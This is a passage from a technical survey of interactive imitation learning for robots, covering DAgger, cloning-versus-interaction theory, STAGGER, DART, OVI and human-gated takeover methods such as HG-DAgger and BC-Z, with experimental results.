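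If the initial demonstrations happen to come mostly from the right side, the learner starts with "always right". Every rollout then goes to that side, and the expert labels its states left, right, right. Most labels remain "right" however many rounds follow, so the learner never switches. This happens a quarter of the time with one initial demonstration and about 0.04% of the time with ten.

This does not contradict the theorem. On the right side, "always right" is the better of the two policies, so its regret is low, but $\epsilon_N$ is still an error on one label in three. A policy class that included going left at the start and right later would avoid this failure.

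Larger policy classes generally reduce this problem, though they can also reduce DAgger's advantage. On 100 random grid worlds with a computed optimal expert, Laskey and colleagues found that DAgger beat cloning when both used linear classifiers. With deep decision trees, both methods reached the expert's performance at the same rate. However, the robot moved in an unintended direction 16% of the time, so even the expert's demonstrations contained many recoveries. Cloning would probably do worse without these errors.

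More flexible policies don't help when the expert acts on information that the learner lacks. *VLX-Go* (Lee, Ying and Zhao, 2026) reports this problem with a simulated robot that uses its camera to follow a person. The expert was a script that had access to everyone's true position, and the learner chose every action during the on-policy rollouts. When the learner lost sight of the person, the script still labeled the correct action as pursuit. Training on these labels taught the policy to speed up when it couldn't see the person, and collisions rose sharply.

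Lee and colleagues therefore kept labels only for states where the person was well framed, where the robot was very close, or where it had lost sight of the person within the past two seconds. With this filter, the success rate with distracting bystanders present rose from 55.8% to 58.2%, and the collision rate fell from 12.1% to 10.1%. On a second task, in which several people fit the description, the success rate barely changed and collisions rose slightly. They advise caution about small differences, since about 23% of episodes changed outcome when they evaluated the same policy twice.

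### Recovery cost and convexity

One task can include both mistakes that are easy to recover from and mistakes that are not. Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, trained a robot arm to push objects aside until it could grasp a target. After cloning, 18.0% of simulated runs reached their limit on steps or travel, and 15.3% failed because an object left the workspace. DAgger reduced the first kind of failure to 2.1% but the second only to 7.2%. Although this is only one task, the result fits the theory, since an expert can make up for a wasted push but can't bring back an object that has left the workspace.

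Strong convexity held in the original experiments, where Ross and colleagues used linear policies with a penalty on large weights. It does not hold for neural networks, because swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, gives different weights that compute the same function, whereas a strongly convex loss has only one minimum. The usual guarantee for online gradient descent also requires convexity, so it doesn't apply either, and the theorem supports using DAgger with modern robot policies only by analogy.

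In practice, networks often improve quickly anyway. In *S2M-Trek*, with five spheres on the robot, behavior cloning alone avoided drops in 4% of trials, and one on-policy round raised this to 72%.

The cost bound requires a loss at least as large as the 0–1 disagreement. With continuous actions, squared error fails this requirement because it is much smaller than the 0–1 disagreement when two commands nearly match. For a policy trained on squared error, such as the kart's, the no-regret argument still limits the average squared error on the states it visits, but bounding task cost from that error requires other assumptions.

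### People as labellers

DAgger also assumes that the expert gives the right action in any state the learner reaches. A person who labels a rollout has to choose each action without seeing its effect. Laskey and colleagues tested whether people can do this in a study of ten Berkeley students who knew robotics but not the algorithms being compared.

The task was to push one object in a cluster of four until its centre was at least 10 cm from the others. The arm could only rotate at its base and extend, and the policy was a deep network that took an overhead camera image as input. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations and labelled 40 rollouts of learned policies, in an order that varied between students. To label a rollout, they watched it on video at half speed and used a mouse to mark what the robot should have done, while an overlay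 showed the size of the movement.

Policies trained on 60 demonstrations succeeded in about 60% of tests, compared with about 40% for policies trained on 20 demonstrations and 40 labelled rollouts. The rollouts contained awkward states that needed complicated recoveries, which may explain the gap. The students may also have labelled the rollouts badly.

In a follow-up test of the labels alone, five of the students drove the robot through five more demonstrations each and then tried to reproduce their own commands through the labelling interface. The correlation between the two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extension. The students had handled these states successfully minutes before, so the difficulty of the states can't explain the mismatch. Some of it may come from switching from a controller to a mouse, but a DAgger user who labels recordings faces much the same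 change of interface.

The study is a small pilot with only two rounds of labelling, and people can label well in easier settings. The kart's expert had to give only one number per image, and Laskey and colleagues list successes with human labels, such as a quadcopter that flew through a forest. But the low correlation with only two degrees of freedom is a bad sign for arms with six or seven. HG-DAgger addresses this problem by letting the expert take control of the robot. Later projects do the same, such as *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026), in which people take over when a box-folding robot struggles.

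### Programs as experts

Labelling in DAgger's original form remains common where a program can be the expert, because a program doesn't need to feel the robot respond. The program is usually a *privileged* policy, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation with access to exact object positions and contact forces. The learner gets only what a real robot could sense. *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes simulator-based training, calls this teacher-student approach "widely adopted" and recommends DAgger for training the student.

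Boyalakuntla and colleagues closely follow the 2011 algorithm to train their clutter-clearing policy. The first round is cloning. In three further rounds, the learner chooses every action, the privileged expert labels every state, and a new network trains from scratch on all the data. They use validation scenes to choose which policy to keep. Their main changes are to label each state with the expert's probabilities for all 16 possible motions and to give extra weight in the loss to decisions with little room for recovery.

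They also checked whether the gain came simply from having more labels:

| Training data | Labels | Success on 511 test scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's states only | 26,373 | 66.7% |
| Learner's states | 26,373 | 87.8% |
| Expert's states only | 111,555 | 78.8% |
| DAgger, all rounds | 111,555 | 90.7% |

With equal numbers of labels, a policy trained on the learner's states scored 21 percentage points higher than one trained on expert-only data, and quadrupling the expert-only data did not close the gap. Most of DAgger's gain came in its first on-policy round. On a real arm, the final policy succeeded in 90% of 40 trials. The privileged expert succeeded in 95% but took almost three times as long, because it had to keep withdrawing the arm so that the camera could see every object.

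Programs also make very large datasets practical. *Dr. Grasp-RL* (2026), a project on grasping with robot hands, used about 92 million expert steps for cloning before DAgger began. A person labelling one step per second without a break would need almost three years. In its DAgger phase, the expert acts in half of the simulated worlds, and the learner acts in the other half without the expert ever taking over. *VIRAL* (2025) similarly combines expert and learner rollouts for a humanoid robot, using the expert's for fast initial learning and the learner's for practice in correcting errors. *E2DRL* (2026), which trains a four-legged robot to avoid obstacles by sight, still uses the original mixing weight $\beta$, lowering it linearly from one to zero during training.

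Even a perfect privileged expert may not demonstrate everything the learner needs. Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, used DAgger to train a humanoid to open doors using only a colour camera and its own joint and motion sensors. Their expert always had the handle's position, so it did not need to keep the handle in view. They therefore continued training the learner with reinforcement learning, rewarding it mainly for getting through the door. The learner then learned to keep objects centred in its camera image, which the expert had never demonstrated.

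## Whether interaction beats collecting more demonstrations

The bounds so far favour DAgger over cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from, but they take the error rate $\epsilon$ as given and don't account for the expert time needed to reach it. An engineer who has an expert for ten hours needs to know whether to use them for labelling the learner's rollouts or for recording more demonstrations. Theorists have given conflicting answers since 2021, mostly because they make different assumptions about the learner and measure the expert's effort in different units.

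### Three regimes

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that many tasks don't need an interactive expert. They assume unlimited demonstrations, so no error comes from having too little data. The need for an interactive expert then depends on whether the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy, a property called *realizability*, and whether the demonstrations cover the states the learner will reach.

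| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert? | Do the demonstrations cover the learner's states? | What is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Irrelevant, since a perfect copy stays on the expert's states | Behavioral cloning |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes | Demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | An expert who labels the learner's states |

Coverage means that no state is more than $K$ times as likely under the learner as under the expert, for some finite $K$. The learner's error rate on its own states is then at most $K\epsilon$. Putting this into the bound based on the recovery cost $u$ gives, for plain cloning,

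$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+\min(T K u\,\epsilon,\ T^2\epsilon).$$

Suppose the mug hangs at an angle in 1% of demonstrated steps but in 10% of the learner's, so $K=10$. A policy with $\epsilon=0.001$ could make all its mistakes on tilted mugs, getting a tenth of those steps wrong. It would then make mistakes on 1% of the steps in its own rollouts, ten times its error rate on the demonstrations. With $T=300$ and $u=15$, the bound is 45, compared with 4.5 if the error rate had stayed at 0.001.

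For the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues propose ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), which focuses the learner's limited capacity on the states it will visit. The engineer runs the learner in a simulator and estimates the ratio of the learner's visits to the expert's for each demonstrated state. This ratio becomes the state's weight in the training loss. In the example, tilted mugs would get a weight of ten and all other states about 0.9. The retrained policy visits different states, so ALICE repeats the process and combines the losses from all rounds, much as DAgger combines data, but without new expert labels. If the weighted error is at most $\epsilon$ and the estimated ratios are off by at most $\gamma$ on average, the extra cost is at most $Tu(\epsilon+\gamma)$.

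Another version of the loss compares the states the learner reaches next with those the expert reached next. It doesn't need coverage, but the learner must be able to return to the expert's usual states in a single step, which a robot that takes 15 steps to pick up a dropped block cannot do. Spencer and colleagues admit that this requirement is often very strong.

"Feedback in Imitation Learning: The Three Regimes of Covariate Shift" could not show a gain from ALICE on the usual benchmarks because behavior cloning left almost no room for improvement. With 25 expert runs, cloning scored 3,258 on the simulated one-legged Hopper, where the expert scored 3,554, and 4,605 on HalfCheetah, where the expert scored 4,487. The paper concludes that these benchmarks belong to the easy regime and don't reproduce the compounding error that engineers see on real robots. The same caution applies to any comparison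 on these tasks, including several below. The paper also suggests that many real tasks fall in the Goldilocks regime, but calls this speculation.

### Cloning with no penalty for length

Unlimited data hides the question of how many demonstrations cloning needs. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that the number need not grow with the length of the task at all. They measure reward instead of cost, so $J$ is now the expected total reward of a run, which lies between 0 and $R$. The expert is deterministic, and the learner chooses from a finite class $\Pi$ of policies that includes the expert's. With $n$ demonstrations and probability at least $1-\delta$, cloning achieves

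$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The older analysis had an additional factor of $T$, the length of the task. If the robot earns only one point, for putting the mug on the shelf, then $R=1$ and the bound no longer depends on $T$. If it can earn a point at every step, then $R=T$ and the bound grows linearly with $T$.

A simpler version of the argument, for deterministic policies, shows why the factor disappears. A policy that departs from the expert somewhere in a fraction $p$ of runs agrees with all $n$ demonstrations with probability $(1-p)^n\le e^{-pn}$. The probability that at least one such policy in the class $\Pi$ agrees with all of them is therefore at most $|\Pi|e^{-pn}$, which equals $\delta$ when $p=\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. So a policy that fits every demonstration very likely departs from the expert in no more than that fraction of runs.

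The fraction of runs containing a disagreement is the same whether the expert or the learner is acting, because both follow the same path until they first disagree. Moving from the expert's states to the learner's therefore adds no error, and each run with a disagreement loses at most $R$. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta=0.05$, at most 1.7% of runs contain a disagreement, whether a run has 30 steps or 3,000.

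The older analysis combined two worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose 1% of 300-step runs contain a mistake. The error rate per step can be as high as 1%, but only if every step in those runs is a mistake. The quadratic bound counts each of these mistakes as if it could lose all 300 points in a separate run, which gives a loss of 900. In fact, only 1% of runs lose any points, and each loses at most 300, so the average loss is at most 3.

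### What logarithmic loss and realizability contribute

The logarithmic loss for each expert action $a$ in state $s$ is $\log(1/\pi(a\mid s))$. The sum of these losses over a run is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy would make that entire sequence of choices. Minimizing the sum over the recorded runs therefore selects the policy that makes those runs most probable, so training measures error on whole runs, as the proof requires.

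Counting mismatches gives a similar guarantee if every candidate policy is deterministic and training finds one that fits the data exactly. If training falls short of the optimum by $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$, the extra loss can reach $RT\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ when counting mismatches but only about $R\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ with logarithmic loss. The gap between these bounds overstates the advantage of logarithmic loss, because its $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is summed over the run, while the $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ for mismatches is averaged per step. The clearer advantage is that logarithmic loss works for policies and experts that choose actions at random.

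Realizability ensures that some candidate fits all the demonstrations, so more data keeps eliminating the wrong ones. If even the best candidate errs on a fraction $\epsilon_{\text{apx}}$ of the expert's steps, more data can't remove that error, and mismatch-counting can lose on the order of $RT\epsilon_{\text{apx}}$. When every step can earn a point, this loss is again quadratic in $T$.

Foster and colleagues varied the length of runs from 50 to 500 steps on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, rescaling the rewards so that the expert's average total stayed the same. Longer runs did not significantly increase the learner's loss on either task. But the learner had the same network architecture as the expert, which guarantees that it could represent the expert's policy (realizability). On a third task, completing strings of nested brackets, the loss did grow with length,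 because longer strings need a more complex policy. Long robot tasks may well be more like the bracket task than the walking task, since folding a shirt involves more kinds of decisions than moving a mug.

### Why interaction does not help in the worst case

Foster and colleagues also prove that when each step offers one point, no algorithm, interactive or not, can guarantee a loss below a constant times $T/n$ on every problem. This holds even when a wrong action loses only one point and the class contains just two policies.

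Interaction can fail to help, as a simple example shows. Suppose a fraction $1/n$ of runs begin with an unusual mug, which stays in front of the robot for the whole run. There are two possible grips for this mug. The expert always uses the same one, and each step with the other grip loses a point. There is about a 37% chance that the mug never appears in $n$ runs, whether the expert or the learner controls the arm. The learner must then guess the grip, and half the time it will guess wrong. A wrong guess loses $T$ points in every run where the mug appears, so the expected loss is about $0.18\,T/n$.

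Under this result, interaction can't have an advantage on every problem, but it can still have one on particular problems. For instance, DAgger improves on cloning when the learner has a separate policy for each time step, because the recovery cost $\mu$ can then replace $R$ in the bound. Nearly all robot policies use the same network at every step, so this case has little practical importance.

They also construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action is a complicated random choice, but the right second action is easy to learn wherever the first one leads. DAgger can copy the first action badly and learn to correct for it at the second step, while a learner with only demonstrations has to copy the first action well. They call such examples "somewhat contrived", but the mechanism resembles ordinary robot work, where a rough approach to a mug does little harm if the arm can adjust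 its grip.

Robots with human experts add two complications. First, human demonstrators vary, and when the expert's choices are random, cloning's error in general shrinks only with $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. On some problems, interaction can't improve on that rate either. Second, robot commands are continuous. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that the proof needs exact matches, which continuous commands almost never allow, so the bound is uninformative for them. Cloning's errors can then compound exponentially in the worst case, although they did not on the simulated walker.

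### Counting labels instead of runs

In the example of the unusual mug, the expert labels $T$ states per run, but they all teach the same thing. One label would have been enough. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, which they revised in December 2025, therefore count the expert's effort in labelled states. Their algorithm, STAGGER, is a version of DAgger that asks for one label per rollout:

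1. Run the current policy for a full rollout.
2. Choose one of the visited states at random.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in that state.
4. Update the policy with this label, and start again.

After $N$ labels, the final policy picks one of the $N$ policies at random at the start of each run and keeps to it. Li and Zhang assume discrete actions and a deterministic expert whose policy is in the class. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is then

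$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le \mu T\,\frac{\log|\Pi|+2\log(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

To compare this with cloning, let each state–action pair in a demonstration cost one unit and each interactive label cost $C$ units. The $N$ interactive labels cost $CN$ units, which would pay for $n=CN/T$ demonstrations. Substituting this into the bound of Foster and colleagues, and leaving out constants and $\delta$, gives

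$$\underbrace{\mu T\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{N}}_{\text{STAGGER}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{R\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{CN/T}=\frac{RT}{C}\cdot\frac{\log|\Pi|}{N}}_{\text{cloning}}.$$

STAGGER has the smaller bound when $\mu<R/C$, or equivalently when

$$C<\frac{R}{\mu}.$$

If a run is worth 100 points and the expert can recover from any mistake by losing 5 points, an interactive label is worth buying as long as it costs less than 20 offline labels. The table shows this for an invented task with $T=100$, $\log|\Pi|=10$ and 1,000 interactive labels, where STAGGER's bound is 5 points.

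| Price of an interactive label, $C$ | Demonstrations for the same money | Cloning's bound, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 | 50 | 20 |
| 20 | 200 | 5 |
| 50 | 500 | 2 |

Because the calculation ignores constants, Li and Zhang require $C$ to be much smaller than $R/\mu$. Both expressions are upper bounds, so the calculation compares guarantees, not measured performance. Still, the condition agrees with common sense about recovery. For a wine glass that breaks when the robot drops it, $\mu$ is close to $R$ and the threshold is about 1. An interactive label costs at least as much as an offline one, so this calculation gives no reason to prefer STAGGER for the glass.

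The proof requires the learner to update after each label. If the expert labels a whole rollout at once, the learner can't use the early labels to choose better states for the later ones, and the number of labels needed can rise by a factor of $T$. Labeling one state per rollout requires many rollouts. For a 30-second robot task, 1,000 labels would take over eight hours of running the robot, not counting the time to reset the scene between rollouts. Li and Zhang don't count the effort of running rollouts, which is reasonable in simulation but not on a physical arm.

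Li and Zhang compared STAGGER with cloning on four simulated locomotion tasks of 1,000 steps, using trained networks as experts. When both kinds of label cost the same, STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels. The gains were larger on the harder tasks, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, than on Ant and Hopper. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover these tasks, because the actions are continuous.

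### Starting with demonstrations

An engineer can combine demonstrations with interactive data. Li and Zhang's hybrid method, WARM-STAGGER, first discards every policy that disagrees with the recorded demonstrations and then runs STAGGER on the rest. Its guarantee is roughly as good as the better of those for cloning and STAGGER alone, except that the cloning term can be larger when the same policy is used at every time step.

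Combining the two methods can also work much better than using either alone. Li and Zhang describe a task like driving along the edge of a cliff, where a wrong action sends the car over and it can't recover. The car occasionally drifts from the edge onto a safe slope, where a wrong action takes it to a rest area. The expert never visits the rest area, so no demonstration shows how to leave it.

Behavior cloning has to learn the right action almost everywhere on the slope, or the car ends up stuck in the rest area. STAGGER's early policies keep driving off the cliff, so the expert sees very little of the road. With WARM-STAGGER, demonstrations teach the car to stay on the edge, and then a single label in the rest area teaches it to leave.

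In a simulation with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, WARM-STAGGER with 800 demonstrated pairs needed far fewer labels to learn than demonstrations or interaction alone. With only 200 pairs, it still first used many labels on the edge states. On the four locomotion tasks, Li and Zhang gave each method the same labeling budget and used an eighth, a quarter or half of WARM-STAGGER's labels for demonstrations. When an interactive label counted as two offline labels, WARM-STAGGER did best with a suitable split. They do not give a rule for finding that split in advance.

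### Widening the demonstrations with noise

Demonstrating under noise, as in the simulations of Zhang and colleagues, also lets the expert cover more states without labelling the learner's rollouts. It is hard to choose noise that resembles the learner's own mistakes, so *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) measures those mistakes and shapes the noise to match.

DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) begins by training a policy on some demonstrations. It then compares this policy $\hat\pi$ with the expert $\pi^*$ on demonstrated states $s_t$, preferably ones held out from training, and computes the covariance of the differences:

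$$\hat\Sigma=\frac1T\,\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)^{\!\top}.$$

If the policy misses the mug mostly sideways, $\hat\Sigma$ describes mostly sideways noise. The engineer scales this noise to match the total error expected of the final policy, records more demonstrations with it, and retrains on all the data. The labels are still the expert's intended commands.

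The supporting theory is weak. Laskey and colleagues show that the learner's error on its own runs differs from its error on the noisy demonstrations by at most $T\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of runs. Without noise, $D$ is infinite for an imperfect learner, because a deterministic expert never takes the learner's wrong actions. Gaussian noise makes $D$ finite by making every action possible. Their result that noise reduces $D$ therefore compares a finite number with an infinite one, so engineers can't use it to predict how much noise will help. They also note that noise doesn't help if the learner can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data.

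On four simulated locomotion tasks with a program as the expert, DART performed as well as DAgger. On the humanoid task, it took a third of the computing time, and the noise it added to the expert's actions reduced the expert's reward during data collection by only 5%. The policies that DAgger ran while collecting data earned over 80% less reward than the expert, which on a physical robot would mean many falls. Noise of equal strength in every direction worked poorly, although Laskey and colleagues did not tune its strength.

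In another test of DART, four people trained a Toyota robot to push objects aside and reach a mustard bottle. Each person gave 10 ordinary demonstrations, followed by 30 more for each method. With noise at three times the measured variance, DART policies succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 49% for ordinary cloning. At six times the variance, DART's success rate was 72%, perhaps because the stronger noise disturbed the demonstrators. This is good evidence that people can demonstrate under moderate noise, but four people is a small sample, and the robot test did not include DAgger.

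DART mainly adds states close to the expert's path. In Spencer and colleagues' terms, it can move a task from the hard regime to the Goldilocks regime, because its noise gives many more states a nonzero probability. But $K$ can remain enormous for a state reached only through an unlikely series of errors, such as a mug hanging by its rim from one finger.

### When the learner cannot copy the expert

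The favourable results for cloning, STAGGER and WARM-STAGGER all assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) study what interaction offers when they assume only that the learner can represent the expert's *value function*, the expected total reward from taking a given action in a given state and letting the expert continue. The value function can be much simpler than the policy. If an expert picks up mugs by the handle or the rim out of habit, and both grips work equally well, a policy has to reproduce the habit, while the value function only has to give both grips the same score.

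The OVI algorithm learns a separate policy for each time step, in order. It runs the policies for the earlier steps to reach states at the current step, which the expert then labels with actions. OVI selects the candidate value function that most favours the expert's actions over the learner's, and makes the learner more likely to choose actions that score highly under that function. It repeats this until the expert's advantage is small under every candidate. Because the true value function is one of the candidates, the learner's true disadvantage must also be small.

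Viano and colleagues prove that demonstrations alone can't achieve this in general. Their counterexample has only two-step tasks and two candidate value functions, yet any offline method may need a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states. Interaction therefore reduces what the learner must be able to represent, and this benefit doesn't depend on the length of the task. However, the number of expert labels in OVI's guarantee grows with the fifth power of $T$.

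One experiment tested a simplified version of OVI on four small control tasks. The expert's network had 64 units in each of two hidden layers, and the learners' networks had between 2 and 64. The interactive methods got 10 rounds of labelled rollouts, and the others got 10 demonstrations. Cloning and DAgger both did well at 64 units but got worse with smaller networks. OVI performed best at every size and still did well with 2 units.

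As DAgger's bound suggests, labelling the learner's states is not enough if the learner is too simple. The experiments involve tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, and it remains open whether the same method would help a robot that works from camera images.

### Which assumptions real robots satisfy

Large networks have made it more plausible that a robot policy can represent the demonstrator's behavior, but it still can't when the demonstrator acts on information the policy lacks, such as how full the mug is. The demonstrations also may not cover the states the policy will reach, because a skilled person rarely lets the mug tilt. Gao and colleagues advise engineers to look for the cause of a failure in data coverage, the length of history or action chunks, training choices and changes at deployment, rather than blame supervised learning itself.

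The case for interaction is strongest when a program labels states in simulation. Rollouts then take little effort, and an interactive label takes little more than an offline one, so $C$ is close to 1. Boyalakuntla and colleagues used this setup for a clutter-clearing robot, and one label on the learner's states was worth more to its policy than four on the expert's.

With a person as the expert, collecting more demonstrations can work better than interaction, as it did in the study of Berkeley students, whose labels often didn't match their own driving. The condition $C<R/\mu$ doesn't account for this because it assumes that every label is correct, whatever its cost. Li and Zhang suggest that a short stretch of corrective driving may cost less than labelling each of its states separately, but leave the cost of that kind of interaction to future work.

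## Human-gated collection: HG-DAgger and later takeover systems

HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger) collects corrective driving of this kind. Kelly and colleagues designed it for human experts rather than programs.

DAgger already gives the expert some control, since at each time step it executes the expert's action with probability $\beta$, the mixing weight, and the learner's action otherwise. At ten steps a second and $\beta=0.5$, control switches about five times a second, which feels to a human driver like a lag in the steering. Kelly and colleagues warn that people adapt to such a lag, often by overcorrecting, so their labels no longer show how they normally drive. A higher $\beta$ gives the driver more control but produces fewer on-policy states.

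### The human gate

HG-DAgger replaces the coin with the expert's own judgement.

1. Record demonstrations and train a first policy on them by behavioral cloning.
2. Run the current policy while the human watches.
3. When the robot leaves what the human considers the safe states, the human takes over, and keeps control until the robot is safe again.
4. Record only the steps in which the human has control.
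5. Add these steps to all earlier data, train the next policy on the total, and return to line 2.

Kelly and colleagues call the safe states the *permitted set* $\mathcal P$. The gate $g(x_t)$ is 0 inside this set and 1 outside it. If $\pi_H$ is the human's policy and $o_t$ the learner's observation, round $i$ adds the data

$$\mathcal D_i=\{(o_t,\pi_H(x_t)) : g(x_t)=1\}.$$

The demonstrations teach the learner the normal path, and the takeovers teach it how to get back to that path.

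The permitted set is fixed in the formula, but nobody writes it down, and a supervisor who is tired or has learned to trust the policy may let the robot go further before stepping in. Kelly and colleagues also note that the method doesn't suit tasks where people can't spot and react to danger quickly.

### A threshold for doubt

HG-DAgger also uses the takeovers to estimate where the finished policy is unsafe. The learner is an ensemble, a group of networks that each predict an action from the same observation. The networks tend to disagree where training data are scarce. If $C_t$ is the covariance matrix of their outputs, the learner's *doubt* is

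$$d_N(o_t)=\lVert \mathrm{diag}(C_t)\rVert_2 .$$

For a car with two commands, the doubt is the square root of the sum of the two squared variances. Variances of 0.03 for steering and 0.04 for speed give a doubt of 0.05.

Each time the human takes over, the program records the doubt at that moment. The threshold $\tau$ is the average of the last quarter of these records, because the policies in later rounds are most like the final one. With 40 takeovers, $\tau$ is the average of the last ten records. The program treats every state with doubt of at most $\tau$ as safe.

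Kelly and colleagues tested the threshold by starting a simulated car in similar-looking states on either side of it. The policy had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre when it started below the threshold, compared with 7.5 collisions and 12.1 departures per kilometre when it started above. The departures also lasted more than twice as long when it started above. They used the threshold only to evaluate the policy, and proposed that a later system could use it to hand control to a more cautious controller.

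The threshold depends on when the supervisor takes over. A late takeover records doubt in more dangerous states, which could make the threshold too permissive. Ensemble disagreement also can't reveal a mistake that all the networks share. If they all learned to open the gripper whenever the lamp is dark, doubt would be low even when opening it was wrong.

### The driving study

The task was to weave between cars parked about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road, each in a randomly chosen lane. The policy received seven numbers, including the moving car's speed and its distance to the next obstacle in each lane, and chose a steering angle and a speed.

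All three methods started from a policy cloned from 10,000 labels and then received 2,000 more in each of five rounds, except that HG-DAgger received fewer in the last round because the learner rarely needed help by then. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than cloning or DAgger. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the perceived steering lag had damaged its labels. The schedule for $\beta$ fits this explanation. As $\beta$ fell from 0.85 in the first round to 0.44 in the fifth, the share of steps on which control changed hands rose from about a quarter to about half. This evidence is indirect, because the study did not compare the labels with normal driving.

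They also trained policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board. A second person, who could see the obstacles, took over by turning an extra steering wheel and returned control with a button. In the final test, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision, DAgger's left the road once and had one collision, and HG-DAgger's did neither. HG-DAgger's distribution of steering angles was 21.1% closer to the human's than DAgger's.

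The reported rates imply that cloning and DAgger each drove only about a kilometre in this test, on five obstacle layouts. Kelly and colleagues warn that the small amount of data limits the statistical significance, and present the result as a reason for further tests. The label counts also don't capture all of the human's effort. DAgger labels every step of a rollout, but HG-DAgger collects labels only while the human drives, so it takes longer to collect 2,000 labels as the policy improves.

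### What the gate leaves out

In the 300-step mug rollout, the gripper starts to drift around step 200, and the human controls the robot from step 211 to step 250. DAgger would label all 300 steps. HG-DAgger has no labels for steps 200 to 210, where the mistake began, so its data include examples of recovering from the drift but not of avoiding it. If the human hadn't noticed the drift, HG-DAgger would have collected no labels from this rollout.

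DAgger's guarantee depends on the learner's error rate over every state it visits. With a human gate, only a fraction $q$ of the steps have labels, and the error rate in the rollout is

$$q\,\epsilon_{\text{takeover}}+(1-q)\,\epsilon_{\text{unlabelled}}.$$

Training on takeovers directly reduces only the first term. In the mug example, $q$ is 40/300, so even a policy that fits the takeover data perfectly has an unknown error rate on the other 87% of the steps. Demonstrations may cover some of those steps, but there are no new labels to confirm this.

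DAgger's proof also requires the rollouts in each round to resemble the learner's own. Ross and colleagues ensure this by shrinking $\beta_i$ on a schedule, but an engineer can't schedule how often a person will need to take over. If a fraction $p_i$ of the rollouts in a round contain a takeover, the states in that round differ from the learner's own distribution by at most $2p_i$, since the other rollouts are entirely the learner's. This difference shrinks as takeovers become rare, but then the human supplies hardly any labels, and the remaining evidence is that a supervisor saw no reason to step in. A guarantee would require assuming that the supervisor catches every costly mistake and proving that retraining makes takeovers rare.

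Kelly and colleagues offer no such proof. *RLIF* (2023) uses takeovers as a reward signal for reinforcement learning and analyses how far the resulting policy falls short of the best possible one. The analysis assumes that the expert judges the learner against a reference policy and would never interrupt the expert's own policy. The result doesn't carry over to HG-DAgger, which clones the human's commands.

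### Where people choose to step in

The human gate also affects which mistakes end up in the data. In a study described in *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with teleoperation experience supervised a simulated robot on three robomimic tasks and tended to take over when its progress stalled. A robot that keeps moving in a slightly wrong way may therefore get less correction than one that has stopped.

The corrections were often poor. *Q-OIL* compares the human's action with the robot's by the best total reward still achievable after each, and the human's action was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Measured against the shortest route, every participant's takeovers were also less efficient than their demonstrations. HG-DAgger gives the human uninterrupted control to get better labels, but someone rescuing a stalled robot may still drive worse than someone starting from a normal position.

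Takeovers that follow a mistake also fill the dataset with recovery movements. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* counted how often policies made such movements when nothing had gone wrong. Across 120 successful runs, policies trained with HG-DAgger on ordinary takeovers made 214 of them. Policies trained on takeovers made before the mistake, by operators who saw the robot's planned path in a headset, made 21. Under plain cloning, however, earlier takeovers raised success on only two of four tasks, made no difference on one and did slightly worse on the other.

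Steps without a takeover also contain information, because the human chose not to intervene. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, object that takeover methods usually ignore this information.

### From cars to robot arms

*BC-Z* (Jang, Irpan and colleagues, 2022) used human gating at a much larger scale, on 12 robot arms and 100 tasks such as placing a bottle in a bowl. Operators first recorded 11,108 full demonstrations. They then supervised the learned policy and could take over by holding an override switch. This added 14,769 episodes over 16 rounds, each using the latest policy.

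To test whether the takeovers helped, Jang and colleagues trained one policy only on full demonstrations and another on the same number of episodes, split equally between full demonstrations and HG-DAgger episodes. Success on the bottle task was 27% with demonstrations alone and 53% with the mixture, and success on a group of eight tasks was 23% and 47%. Extra human control can't explain the gain, because the robot controls itself for part of an HG-DAgger episode.

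Takeovers did not make up for too little variety in the data. Jang and colleagues trained separate policies for four tasks outside the training set, each on more than 300 demonstrations that included takeovers, and all of them failed completely. They also tried adding noise to the expert's commands, as in DART, but found this made demonstrating harder.

In supervised collection, the number of takeovers per episode also gives a running estimate of how good the policy is. Jang and colleagues found that policies with fewer takeovers succeeded more often. But for this comparison they counted an episode as a success only if it had no takeovers, so the two measures overlap by definition. A more nervous supervisor would also raise the takeover rate even if the policy stayed the same.

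### The moment of handover

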